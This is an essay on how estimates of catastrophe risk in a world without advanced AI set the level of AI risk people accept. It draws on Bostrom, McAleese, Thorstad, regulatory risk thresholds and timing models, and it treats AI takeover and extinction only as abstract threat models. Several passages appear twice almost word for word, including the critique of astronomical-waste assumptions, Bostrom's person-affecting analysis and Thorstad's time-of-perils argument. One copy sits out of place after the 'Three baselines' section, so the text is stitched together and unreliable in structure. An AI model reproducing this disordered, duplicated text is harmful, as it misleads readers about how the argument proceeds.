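# How judgments of a world without advanced AI set the level of AI risk people accept

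## Judging AI risk against a world without advanced AI

Some researchers and technologists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans, and some of them want to build it anyway. One reason they give is that the world without it is dangerous too. Everyone now alive will die, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilization before then, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might cure aging and prevent war. On this reasoning, the amount of AI risk worth accepting depends on the *baseline*, the future that would occur without the AI system in question.

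Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that building advanced AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that if it goes well, it will protect humanity from most other dangers. Ruth thinks that without advanced AI, medicine will improve slowly, the nuclear powers will go on avoiding war, and the chance of catastrophe this century is perhaps 1%. To her, building it looks like a tenfold increase in danger. Omar puts the chance of catastrophe without AI at 30%, so he sees the same project as cutting the danger by two thirds. Learning more about how AI systems work would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI.

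In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom frames the decision as Omar does, as a choice between "different risky trajectories". He considers it closer to risky surgery for a fatal illness than to Russian roulette. Ruth can accept that framing and still think that the patient, humanity without advanced AI, is fairly healthy.

The 10% in the example is a common figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 10% as the result of asking 241 language models from 33 developers a similar question.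 These models learn from human writing, so their answer probably reflects the human debate more than it adds to it.

### What the probabilities refer to

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as survival under a tyranny that never ends. A person's *p(doom)* is their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but not everyone uses the term this way. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. A collapse from which the survivors rebuild in three hundred years would count as doom if the word includes the collapse of civilization, but not if it means only extinction. Anyone comparing a p(doom) with the risk of nuclear war therefore has to count the same outcomes for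 both.

The conditions a risk estimate assumes matter as much as the outcome it describes. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, relies on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Ord allowed for the serious effort that people will probably make to prevent one. McAleese's own guess was 50% for a system launched in 2022, with little of that work done.

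Both estimates concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The comparison with other dangers requires a system of roughly that power, since an AI that could only write good software would not abolish war or disease. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, would pose no threat itself and would be powerful enough to remove the other threats.

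An argument of this kind yields an *acceptable-risk threshold*, the highest probability of AI catastrophe at which the argument still favors going ahead. Each argument has its own threshold, so a person who finds several arguments persuasive may have conflicting thresholds.

### Three baselines

People who say that the world without AI is bad may have quite different things in mind, and they often run them together.

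In a world without advanced AI, everyone now living will die unless medicine changes drastically. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other causes, or about 62 million a year. These deaths are not an existential catastrophe, because children replace their parents and civilization continues.

A world without advanced AI could also suffer a catastrophe that ends civilization, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic from which humanity never recovers. This loss is uncertain, and it would include future generations as well as people alive today. The baseline probability for this risk should be lower than the probability of a terrible war, because humanity could recover from a war that killed billions of people.

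The last is a future in which humanity survives but stagnates, or gives up advanced AI permanently and never obtains what it would have made possible. Nobody need die early in such a future, and its inhabitants might be content, but it could still count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above if the lost potential was large enough and the loss was permanent. A ban is not always meant to be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favoring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A critic who accuses them of throwing away humanity's future may therefore be attacking a position they don't hold.

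How much each baseline matters depends on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist anyway, matter. Daily deaths are then very important, and extinction is bad because it kills people who would otherwise have lived some decades longer. On an *impersonal view*, possible future people count too, so extinction is far worse than ordinary mortality because it prevents those people from existing, even though everyone alive now dies in both cases. The fact that we will all die anyway is therefore a strong reason to gamble on AI under the person-affecting view but a weak one under the impersonal view. The prospect of a nuclear war that nobody survives matters under both.

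### The simplest rule

Suppose that without AI humanity faces a probability *b* of ruin over some period. Suppose also that AI would remove all of that risk, at the price of a one-off risk *a* that the AI itself brings ruin. Humanity survives with probability 1 − *b* if it forgoes AI and 1 − *a* if it builds it. Building AI improves the odds of survival only if

*a* < *b*.

The highest acceptable AI risk equals *b*, the risk of not surviving without advanced AI. If *b* is 10%, an AI with a 4% risk raises the chance of survival from 90% to 96%, one with a 10% risk leaves it at 90%, and one with a 15% risk lowers it to 85%. Ruth, whose *b* is 1%, should therefore refuse an AI with a 10% risk, while Omar, whose *b* is 30%, should accept it.

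McAleese offers a less hypothetical case, adding up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangerous future technologies to get a risk of about 8% this century, against about 10% for AI. Taken literally, the rule narrowly favors not building AI. But both figures are guesses that could easily be wrong by more than the two percentage points between them, and McAleese treats the two risks as roughly equal.

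The rule rests on strong assumptions. It counts only survival, so a miserable future in which humanity survives scores the same as a splendid one. It also assumes that AI removes the whole baseline risk; if AI removes only part, the threshold falls below *b*. Finally, it assumes that AI removes the risk at once. The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* disputes this timing for biological risk, the case that matters most to many advocates. It treats synthetic biology as the largest extinction risk apart from superintelligence, and accepts that an aligned superintelligence could shut down dangerous research or stop an engineered plague. But it predicts that AI will increase the biological danger first.

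The rule also does not suit personal death as a baseline. Without radically better medicine, the probability that a given person eventually dies is practically 100%. Using that probability as *b* would justify any AI risk short of certainty and would treat dying next year as no worse than dying at ninety. An argument from personal death has to count years of life gained and lost instead.

### Comparing a yearly risk with a one-off risk

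Most dangers in the baseline are *background risks*, also known as state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays in its present condition. Nuclear war is the standard example, since each year with large arsenals is another year in which someone might use them. A *transition risk*, or step risk, is a one-off risk that people take when they make a dangerous change, such as launching superintelligence. Comparing a yearly background risk directly with a transition risk is a mistake, because the first is a rate and the second is a total.

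The rate in question is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. To turn it into a total, one multiplies the yearly chances of survival. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability of catastrophe within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If a world without advanced AI faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, its chance of getting through a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The cumulative risk is therefore about 9.5%, almost as large as a 10% gamble on AI, even though the yearly risk is a hundred times smaller. Adding up the yearly risks gives a reasonable approximation when they are small but overstates the total when they are larger. At 1% a year, the sum over a century is 100%, while the actual risk is about 63%.

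| Hazard rate | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Whether someone accepts a given AI risk can depend on the period over which they count the background risk. At 0.1% a year, the background risk takes about 105 years to reach 10%, so a person who looks fifty years ahead would turn down the 10% gamble and a person who looks two centuries ahead would accept it. Over a long enough period, the cumulative background risk exceeds any AI risk below 100%, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard rate never falls.

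Many writers on existential risk expect it to fall. The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk instead stays at 20% in every century, humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries on average, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1% a century. He considers the hypothesis poorly supported. The comparison with AI depends on why the risk would fall, as well as whether it would. If better institutions would end the perilous period without AI, the baseline risk stops growing and a long wait becomes acceptable. But the risk of waiting keeps growing if only superintelligence could end the period.

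### Absolute standards and comparisons

Regulators had to decide how much risk to accept long before the question arose for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a guide to the subject, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980). One way to set a limit is an absolute safety standard, which caps the risk from an activity regardless of the alternative. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British regulators regard a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

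A 10% chance that AI kills everyone fails such a test. Even if spread equally over a century, it would expose each person to a risk of about 0.1% a year, ten times the level that the British regulators reject. Omar would reply that a reactor competes with other ways of making electricity, whereas nobody can opt out of the dangers in the baseline.

The other way to set a limit is to compare the activity with its alternative, as the rule *a* < *b* does. European transport regulators use a modest version, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Absolute limits can also come from comparisons. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators have set them by considering the risks people already take in driving, or by comparing nuclear power with coal. But those regulators made the comparison once, in advance, and then kept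 the limit. Koessler and colleagues see this as a protection against motivated reasoning, since a company that decides what risk is acceptable after measuring it has a strong incentive to accept what it finds. Making a new comparison for each decision gives up some of that protection. It also adds a second uncertain number, the baseline, which a developer eager to build can push upward.

AI companies already make a narrower comparison when they estimate *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk grows. According to *Evaluating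 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. A company's baseline may therefore include a great deal of dangerous AI, while the baseline Ruth and Omar disagree about includes no advanced AI. A person can accept a risk under one of these comparisons and reject it under the other.

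Risk modelers also tend to compare the risk of a harm with AI to the risk of the same harm without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk of the same harm, such as a cyberattack, without the use of language models. The modelers note that loss of control over AI has no baseline in this sense, because it could not happen without AI. By that definition, the whole 10% is new risk. Omar's case requires combining the risks of every kind of catastrophe into one total, so that a lower risk of war or plague can offset a new risk from AI.

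Whether that trade is a good one depends on how likely nuclear, biological and climate catastrophes are without advanced AI, and on models that use this baseline risk to calculate how much AI risk is acceptable. How people actually decide is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from decision-makers' own statements, surveys and experiments with gambles.

According to a later reference entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, writers usually use the phrase to mean the value lost if humans never settle space, for instance because an asteroid wipes them out. Bostrom used it to mean the value lost by settling space late.

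Some critics reject the argument's moral assumptions. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay that opposes a long halt to AI development, identifies four of these assumptions. The first is that value rises in proportion to resources, so that two galaxies are twice as good as one. The second is that existing people are replaceable, so that it would be no loss if a different population painlessly took their place. The third is that a civilization that settles space after a long delay is as good as one that settles it soon. The fourth is that good things count for no less when they happen later.

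Bostrom had already relaxed some of these conditions. He argued that only a significant part of what is valuable needs to add up across people, and that the conclusion still holds with some discounting of the future. The discounting must be slight, though. At a steady discount of 1% a year, a billion good years are worth about as much as a hundred undiscounted ones, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth only about one year of delay.

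The assumption that delay won't change the quality of the eventual civilization also matters more than it seems to, because lost time alone reduces the value of the future so little. If each century of cultural change lowered the civilization's expected value by 1%, that loss would be about 100,000 times the loss from the time itself, and it would act like an extra background risk. But delay could also improve the civilization. The essay mentions Toby Ord's proposal that humanity reflect for a long time before taking irreversible steps, and the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that this might take a million years.

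Bostrom reached a less definite answer on a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction is bad because it would shorten existing lives by perhaps 40 years on average. For the six billion people alive in 2003, that would be an enormous disaster, but Bostrom placed it on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would therefore not automatically take priority over everything else.

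But some existing people might live long enough to benefit, if a medical breakthrough halted aging in time. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, and the benefit could be billions of subjective years of life. For someone who holds a person-affecting view, humanity therefore has to reach the stars in time for people alive now to be there. This is a reason for speed, but it has to be weighed against the risk that speed kills everyone. Bostrom returned to the person-affecting side of the problem in the 2026 paper on superintelligence, and left a planned analysis of the best timing from the impersonal side for later work.

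The usual reason for thinking that the risk is high now is that technology has become very destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive still. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to cope, but Thorstad finds no account of how this would reduce the risk as much as the argument requires. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments care about all of humanity instead of their own citizens. Since several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, joining them into one could make reducing the risk at most about twenty times as important to them. The bottom row of the table requires the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000. (Economic models in which richer societies buy more safety are another possible way out, which a later section takes up.)

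Thorstad leaves superintelligence out of this survey because, he says, it raises too many questions for one paper. But many people who expect a time of perils are counting on AI to end it. If they accept his objections to the other ways it could end, they have to rely on AI even more.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who care to varying degrees about their descendants. They can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but nothing makes up for the extinction of everyone. A higher extinction risk therefore makes them more impatient and gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it. On this model, people who believe civilization is doomed anyway would be less willing to spend years making AI safe.

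## Arguments from humanity's whole future

On an impersonal view, future people are the main thing at stake in a decision about AI, because they could vastly outnumber the people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many there could be, to work out how much would be lost by delaying the technology their lives would depend on. He concluded from the estimate that safety matters far more than speed, even though it seems to be a reason for haste.

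### Why safety outweighs speed

Stars give off energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people, and humanity forgoes that energy until it settles space. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. Computers built around a single star might perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could sustain 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 potential human lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

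Bostrom then compared this loss with the loss from never settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could realistically shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the resources stay usable for one billion years and yield the same value each year, a year's delay loses one billionth of the total. Raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point adds one hundredth of the total, as much as avoiding ten million years of delay would. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore try to minimize existential risk, and can almost ignore when settlement begins.

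The number of lives lost per second doesn't affect this comparison. A year's delay would lose the same tiny fraction of the total whether that fraction is 10^20 lives or 10^36.

The argument does not favor delay for its own sake, because waiting exposes humanity to background risk, which matters far more than the lost time. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, a year's wait puts a thousandth of the expected future in danger, a million times as much as the lost year itself takes away. An impersonal argument for building AI soon therefore has to show that doing so improves the odds of survival. Omar, who thinks the world without AI is dangerous, can try to show that, but the trillions of lives lost with each second of delay add almost nothing to his case.

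In the paper's title, Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from settling space late. According to a later reference entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, the phrase has come to usually mean the loss from never settling it, for instance because an asteroid has wiped humanity out.

Some critics reject the argument's moral assumptions. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay that opposes a long halt to AI development, identifies four. The first is that value rises in proportion to resources, so two galaxies are twice as good as one. The second is that existing people are replaceable, so it would be no loss if a different population painlessly took their place. The third is that a civilization that settles space after a long delay is as good as one that settles it soon, and the fourth is that good things count for no less when they happen later.

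Bostrom had already relaxed some of these conditions. He argued that the conclusion holds if a significant part of what is valuable adds up across people, and that it still holds if the future is discounted somewhat. But the discount has to be small. At a steady 1% a year, a billion good years are worth about as much as a hundred undiscounted ones, and reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies only about one year of delay.

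Delay itself loses so little value that even a slow change in the quality of the eventual civilization would matter more. If each century of cultural change lowered that civilization's expected value by 1%, the loss would be about 100,000 times the loss from delay alone. It would act like an extra background risk. But delay could also improve the eventual civilization. The essay mentions Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should reflect for a long time before taking irreversible steps, and the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that this reflection might take a million years.

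Bostrom reached a less definite answer on a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction is bad because it would shorten each existing life by perhaps 40 years on average. He considered that an enormous disaster for the six billion people alive in 2003, but on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else.

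Some existing people might live long enough to benefit, however, if a medical breakthrough halted aging in time. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, and the benefit could be billions of subjective years of life. Someone who holds a person-affecting view therefore has a reason to want humanity to reach the stars soon enough for people alive now to be there, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence returns to the person-affecting side of the problem. He had planned to analyze the best timing from the impersonal side as well, but left that for later work.

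### When to launch

The impersonal side of the problem has a simple mathematical form. Let λ be the hazard rate of the background risk, and let *r*(*T*) be the transition risk if someone launches superintelligence *T* years from now. The chance that humanity lasts until the launch is exp(−λ*T*), which is the continuous version of multiplying yearly survival chances together. The chance that it survives the launch as well is

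*P*(*T*) = exp(−λ*T*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)).

Only survival counts in this formula, which fits Bostrom's argument, and a successful launch ends all further risk. The best launch date is the *T* that maximizes *P*.

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is the chance that a background catastrophe strikes in the meantime, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well: λ(1 − *r*) per year. The benefit is that researchers have more time to make the launch safer. Assume that their work shrinks the transition risk at a constant rate δ, so that *r*(*T*) = *r*(0) × exp(−δ*T*). The benefit is then δ*r* per year. It is large while the AI is still very dangerous and shrinks as the danger does. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when δ*r*\* = λ(1 − *r*\*), or

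*r*\* = λ / (λ + δ).

This *r*\* is the acceptable-risk threshold for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and can choose the launch date. Humanity should launch if the transition risk is at or below *r*\* and wait if it is higher.

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls by about 10% of its value each year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the transition risk starts at 10%, it takes 23 years to reach that threshold. Waiting that long adds a background risk of 2.3% but raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 90% to almost 97%. The table gives *r*\* for other combinations.

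| Background risk | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 3% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% a year | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% a year | 50% | 25% | 9.1% |

The threshold for acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the world's danger to the speed of safety research, so making the research ten times slower raises the threshold exactly as much as making the world ten times more dangerous.

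Ruth and Omar look closer together in this model than they did under the simple rule. Omar's 30% chance of catastrophe this century amounts to about 0.36% a year. Under the simple rule, which only let him launch now or never, he could accept any AI risk up to 30%. If he can also wait, and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, his threshold drops to 3.4%. Faced with an AI risk of 10%, he should wait about eleven years. Ruth, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a century, has a threshold of 0.1% and should wait about 46 years at the same AI risk. If that risk fell by only 1% a year, Omar's threshold would be 26% and he should launch at once. He and Ruth therefore need to discuss the pace of safety research as well as how dangerous the world is without advanced AI.

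If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity's chance of surviving without superintelligence shrinks toward zero over time. Even launching it with a 99% risk of extinction would then be better than never launching it, because a 1% chance of survival would remain. The same assumption limits how long it can make sense to wait. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting 105 years, so even a perfectly safe launch after that would be worse than a launch today with a 10% risk.

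This is a reason to launch eventually, but it does not justify a 99% risk now, when waiting could make the launch much safer. It also holds only if the background risk never falls toward zero. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year but falls by 1% of its value each year as institutions and defenses improve. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever without superintelligence. Launching with a 10% risk of extinction would then not improve humanity's chance of survival.

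So far λ has stood for the risk to humanity as a whole. Governments care more about their own survival, and a government that fears a nuclear attack may face a much higher risk than humanity does. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, its threshold is about 9%, while humanity's is about 1%. A rational, well-informed government could therefore launch a system that everyone else would want it to hold back.

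Because of this gap, safety research can do harm. Suppose the transition risk is 15% and the government is waiting to launch. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, and the government launches immediately, although humanity would have gained from waiting another 21 years. Whether the technique has done harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have waited five years for the risk to fall to 9% and then launched, humanity is better off with the technique. Humanity is worse off if those five years would have produced a treaty or allowed a more cautious country to take the lead.

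### Trading AI risk against other risks

How fast delay reduces AI risk is hard to estimate. McAleese tried in 2022, starting from a guess that a superintelligence launched that year would carry a 50% risk. If solving the alignment problem took about 50 years of steady progress, as McAleese supposed, each year of delay would cut the risk by about one percentage point.

McAleese compared this gain with Ord's estimates for dangers that accumulate with time. These include nuclear war and climate change, each with a risk of about one in 1,000 per century, and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, with a combined risk of one in 10,000 per century. The total came to roughly 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from alignment research. McAleese concluded that if these were the only dangers besides AI, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand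 years without accumulating much risk.

The case for hurrying rests almost entirely on technologies that do not exist yet. Engineered pandemics and other new dangers made up the 8% risk that McAleese found roughly equal to the 10% risk from AI. From this McAleese inferred that delay would reduce total risk if AI was the larger danger and might increase it if the other technologies were. But the timing model compares the background risk added by each year of waiting with the AI risk removed. Spread over a century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, or about a twelfth of the one percentage point by which McAleese expects a year of alignment research to reduce AI risk. On these numbers, waiting the full 50 years would add about 4 percentage points of background risk and remove nearly all of the 50% risk from AI. Waiting for centuries would be a mistake, as McAleese also says, because little AI risk would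 be left to remove by then.

The numbers are guesses, and some of the reasons for doubting them favor a shorter wait. Alignment researchers may solve the easy problems first and make less progress in later years. They may also learn most in the last years before superintelligence, when they can work on systems that resemble it. If so, a delay that keeps them from working on such systems would improve safety less than its length suggests. A delay could also create a *hardware overhang*, in which chips keep getting cheaper until many groups can afford to build a superintelligence, including groups with no safety staff. McAleese thought this would probably make matters worse.

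The order in which technologies arrive gives another reason for speed. In a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom explained that if synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology come before superintelligence, humanity has to survive three separate dangers, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the other two. If each danger carries a 10% risk, facing all three in turn leaves a 73% chance of survival, while facing AI first leaves 90%. Even if rushing doubled the AI risk to 20%, facing AI first would still be safer, and this would change only if the AI risk exceeded 27%.

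Bostrom added that the real choice is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI. McAleese makes the same objection and suggests that governments could slow the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that superintelligence would still arrive before the dangerous ones without being developed any faster. But this policy, called differential technological development, requires international cooperation on several technologies at once, and a world capable of that might also be capable of managing them without superintelligence.

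To protect the long future, a delay also has to improve humanity's odds of survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a model in which science leads into a dangerous period, and pausing science for a year postpones that period by a year. Humanity still has to live through it to reach the long future. In the timing model's terms, such a pause has a δ of zero. It may give people another year of ordinary life, but it does not improve the odds of survival unless they use the year to prepare.

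### Whether AI would end the time of perils

All these calculations assume that the future will be very long if AI goes well. Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*, which starts with a model where humanity faces the same extinction risk, *r*, in every century and each century is worth the same amount, *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of only four centuries when *r* is 20%.

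Suppose someone cuts the risk in the present century by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The gain is *fv*, whatever *r* is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to cut, but it also shortens the future that the cut would save, and in this model the two effects cancel. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. For example, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% a century as when it is 0.2%.

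Even under more generous assumptions, a high risk per century limits the value of reducing that risk. Thorstad considers a case where the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk per century is 0.2%, but less than five times if it is 20%. If each century has the same value, even cutting a 20% risk by nine tenths in every century forever would be worth only 45 times the value of the present century.

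The objection weakens both sides of the argument over AI. If humanity can expect only four more centuries, a one-percentage-point improvement in the odds of a good transition is worth about four years of delay, not the ten million in Bostrom's calculation, so the impersonal case for extreme patience fails. Omar's case for gambling also fails if the risk stays at 20% per century after AI arrives, because AI would not have reduced it. To justify the gamble by appeal to a vast future, he needs the risk to be high without AI and very low afterward, which means a "time of perils" that AI would end.

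Thorstad works out how short the perilous period must be and how safe the world must become. If the risk is 20% a century until that period ends, a 10% cut in this century's risk has the values below, given as multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century afterward | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
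| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for the weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving it. The other is in danger for a year and is so unlikely to survive that they would do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that humanity is in the position of the person with a dangerous weekend. The usual reason for thinking that the risk is high now is that technology has become very destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive still. The astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to cope, but Thorstad finds no account of how this would reduce the risk as much as the argument requires. Greater international unity, for example, would lead governments to care about all of humanity instead of their own citizens.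 For a country with 5% of the world's population, that would make reducing the risk twenty times as important. The bottom row of the table requires the risk itself to fall by a factor of 2,000. (Economic models in which richer societies buy more safety offer another possible way out, which a later section takes up.)

Thorstad leaves superintelligence out of this survey, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. But many people who expect a time of perils are counting on AI to end it. If they accept his objections to the other ways it could end, they have to rely on AI even more.

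Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a similar effect of pessimism on patience in an economic model of people who care to varying degrees about their descendants. These people can at least partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but nothing makes up for human extinction. A higher extinction risk therefore makes them more impatient and gives them less incentive to invest in preventing extinction. If real people behave this way, believing that civilization is doomed anyway would make them less willing to spend years making AI safe.

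*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects to treating extinction risk as constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is implausibly low according to the reply. Superintelligence may be impossible, in which case it poses no risk. If it is possible, humanity has to survive its arrival once and may not face the same danger again every century.

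Using a single average rate also understates the chance of long-term survival. Suppose that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year. The average is 0.055%, which compounds to a 0.4% chance of surviving 10,000 years. But humanity has a 37% chance of lasting that long at the lower rate and almost no chance at the higher one, so the overall chance is about 18%. Over long periods, the safer possibilities account for nearly all of the expected future. For the same reason, a civilization that had already lasted 5,000 years could be almost certain that it lived under the lower rate.

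A single benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might neutralize all the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* allows a 5 or 10% chance that this or some other development secures humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% instead of 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that it was a subjective judgment. But the argument can still hold with a much lower figure. A 5% chance of lasting a billion years gives an expected 50 million years, and a 0.5% chance gives five million, both far more than Thorstad's four centuries.

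This is a good answer to the claim that a dangerous century makes the far future unimportant. But it isn't enough for Omar to decide whether to gamble, because humanity might also reach lasting safety without AI. Suppose he puts the chance of that at 5%, and thinks a successful AI transition would raise it to 50%. He should then prefer a launch with an 89% risk to never launching, because an 11% chance of surviving the launch, followed by a 50% chance of lasting safety, gives 5.5% overall. If he puts the chance without AI at 45%, the highest risk he can accept falls to 10%. The result depends on these probabilities more than on almost anything else in the argument, and there is very little evidence about them.

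Humanity might also face other dangers after AI. *How bad would human extinction be?*, from the research organization Rethink Priorities, proposes that humanity may face several "great filters", or periods of unusually high risk. The time of perils is the special case in which there is only one. A superintelligence with permanent control could prevent later filters, but that control would also make a bad outcome irreversible if the AI or the people directing it had the wrong goals.

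### A pause that becomes permanent

The timing model assumes that humanity can stop waiting whenever it likes. In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom worried about a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatized that a ban on it lasts forever. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. But he believed that every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence, and that humanity might die of something else, such as synthetic biology, without ever having tried to build it. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, the view that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy is common among people who worry about existential risk.

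On an impersonal view, a permanent ban on advanced AI could be nearly as bad as extinction. If it counts as a total loss, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh the benefit of waiting. Omar's eleven-year wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 93%, so he should launch now if the pause has more than about a 3% chance of never ending. Ruth's 46-year wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to over 99%, so she can accept about a 9% chance of a permanent ban. The possibility of a permanent ban matters less when today's AI is more dangerous. If the current AI risk is 50%, Omar should still wait unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 43%.

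*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* puts the chance of a long pause at between 10% and 50%, counting only laws that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Those laws might not last forever, and the essay describes a permanent ban as not particularly plausible. Its historical examples include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists lifted quickly, and Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. A pause on AI might also last longer than intended if developers had to prove their systems safe before resuming, because nobody knows how to do that. Governments might also hesitate to end a long pause for fear that developers would make a sudden leap with the better chips available by then.

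Germany's decision did not stop other countries from building reactors, though, and a permanent ban on AI would have to hold everywhere. The essay estimates that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million when the essay was written. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, and in computer vision, better methods have halved the computing needed for a given performance about every nine months. To keep a ban in force for more than a few decades, governments would probably need a worldwide police state. A reader objected that governments would sooner give up the pause than accept a police state. If that is right, a pause is unlikely to lead to either a police state or a permanent ban.

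A very long but temporary ban could still be disastrous, depending on the background risk. A thousand-year delay wastes about a millionth of a billion-year future. If the background risk is 0.003% a year, as McAleese estimates, the delay also carries about a 3% risk of catastrophe, which is reasonable to accept in order to remove a large AI risk. If it is 0.1% a year, the risk of catastrophe over the delay rises to 63%.

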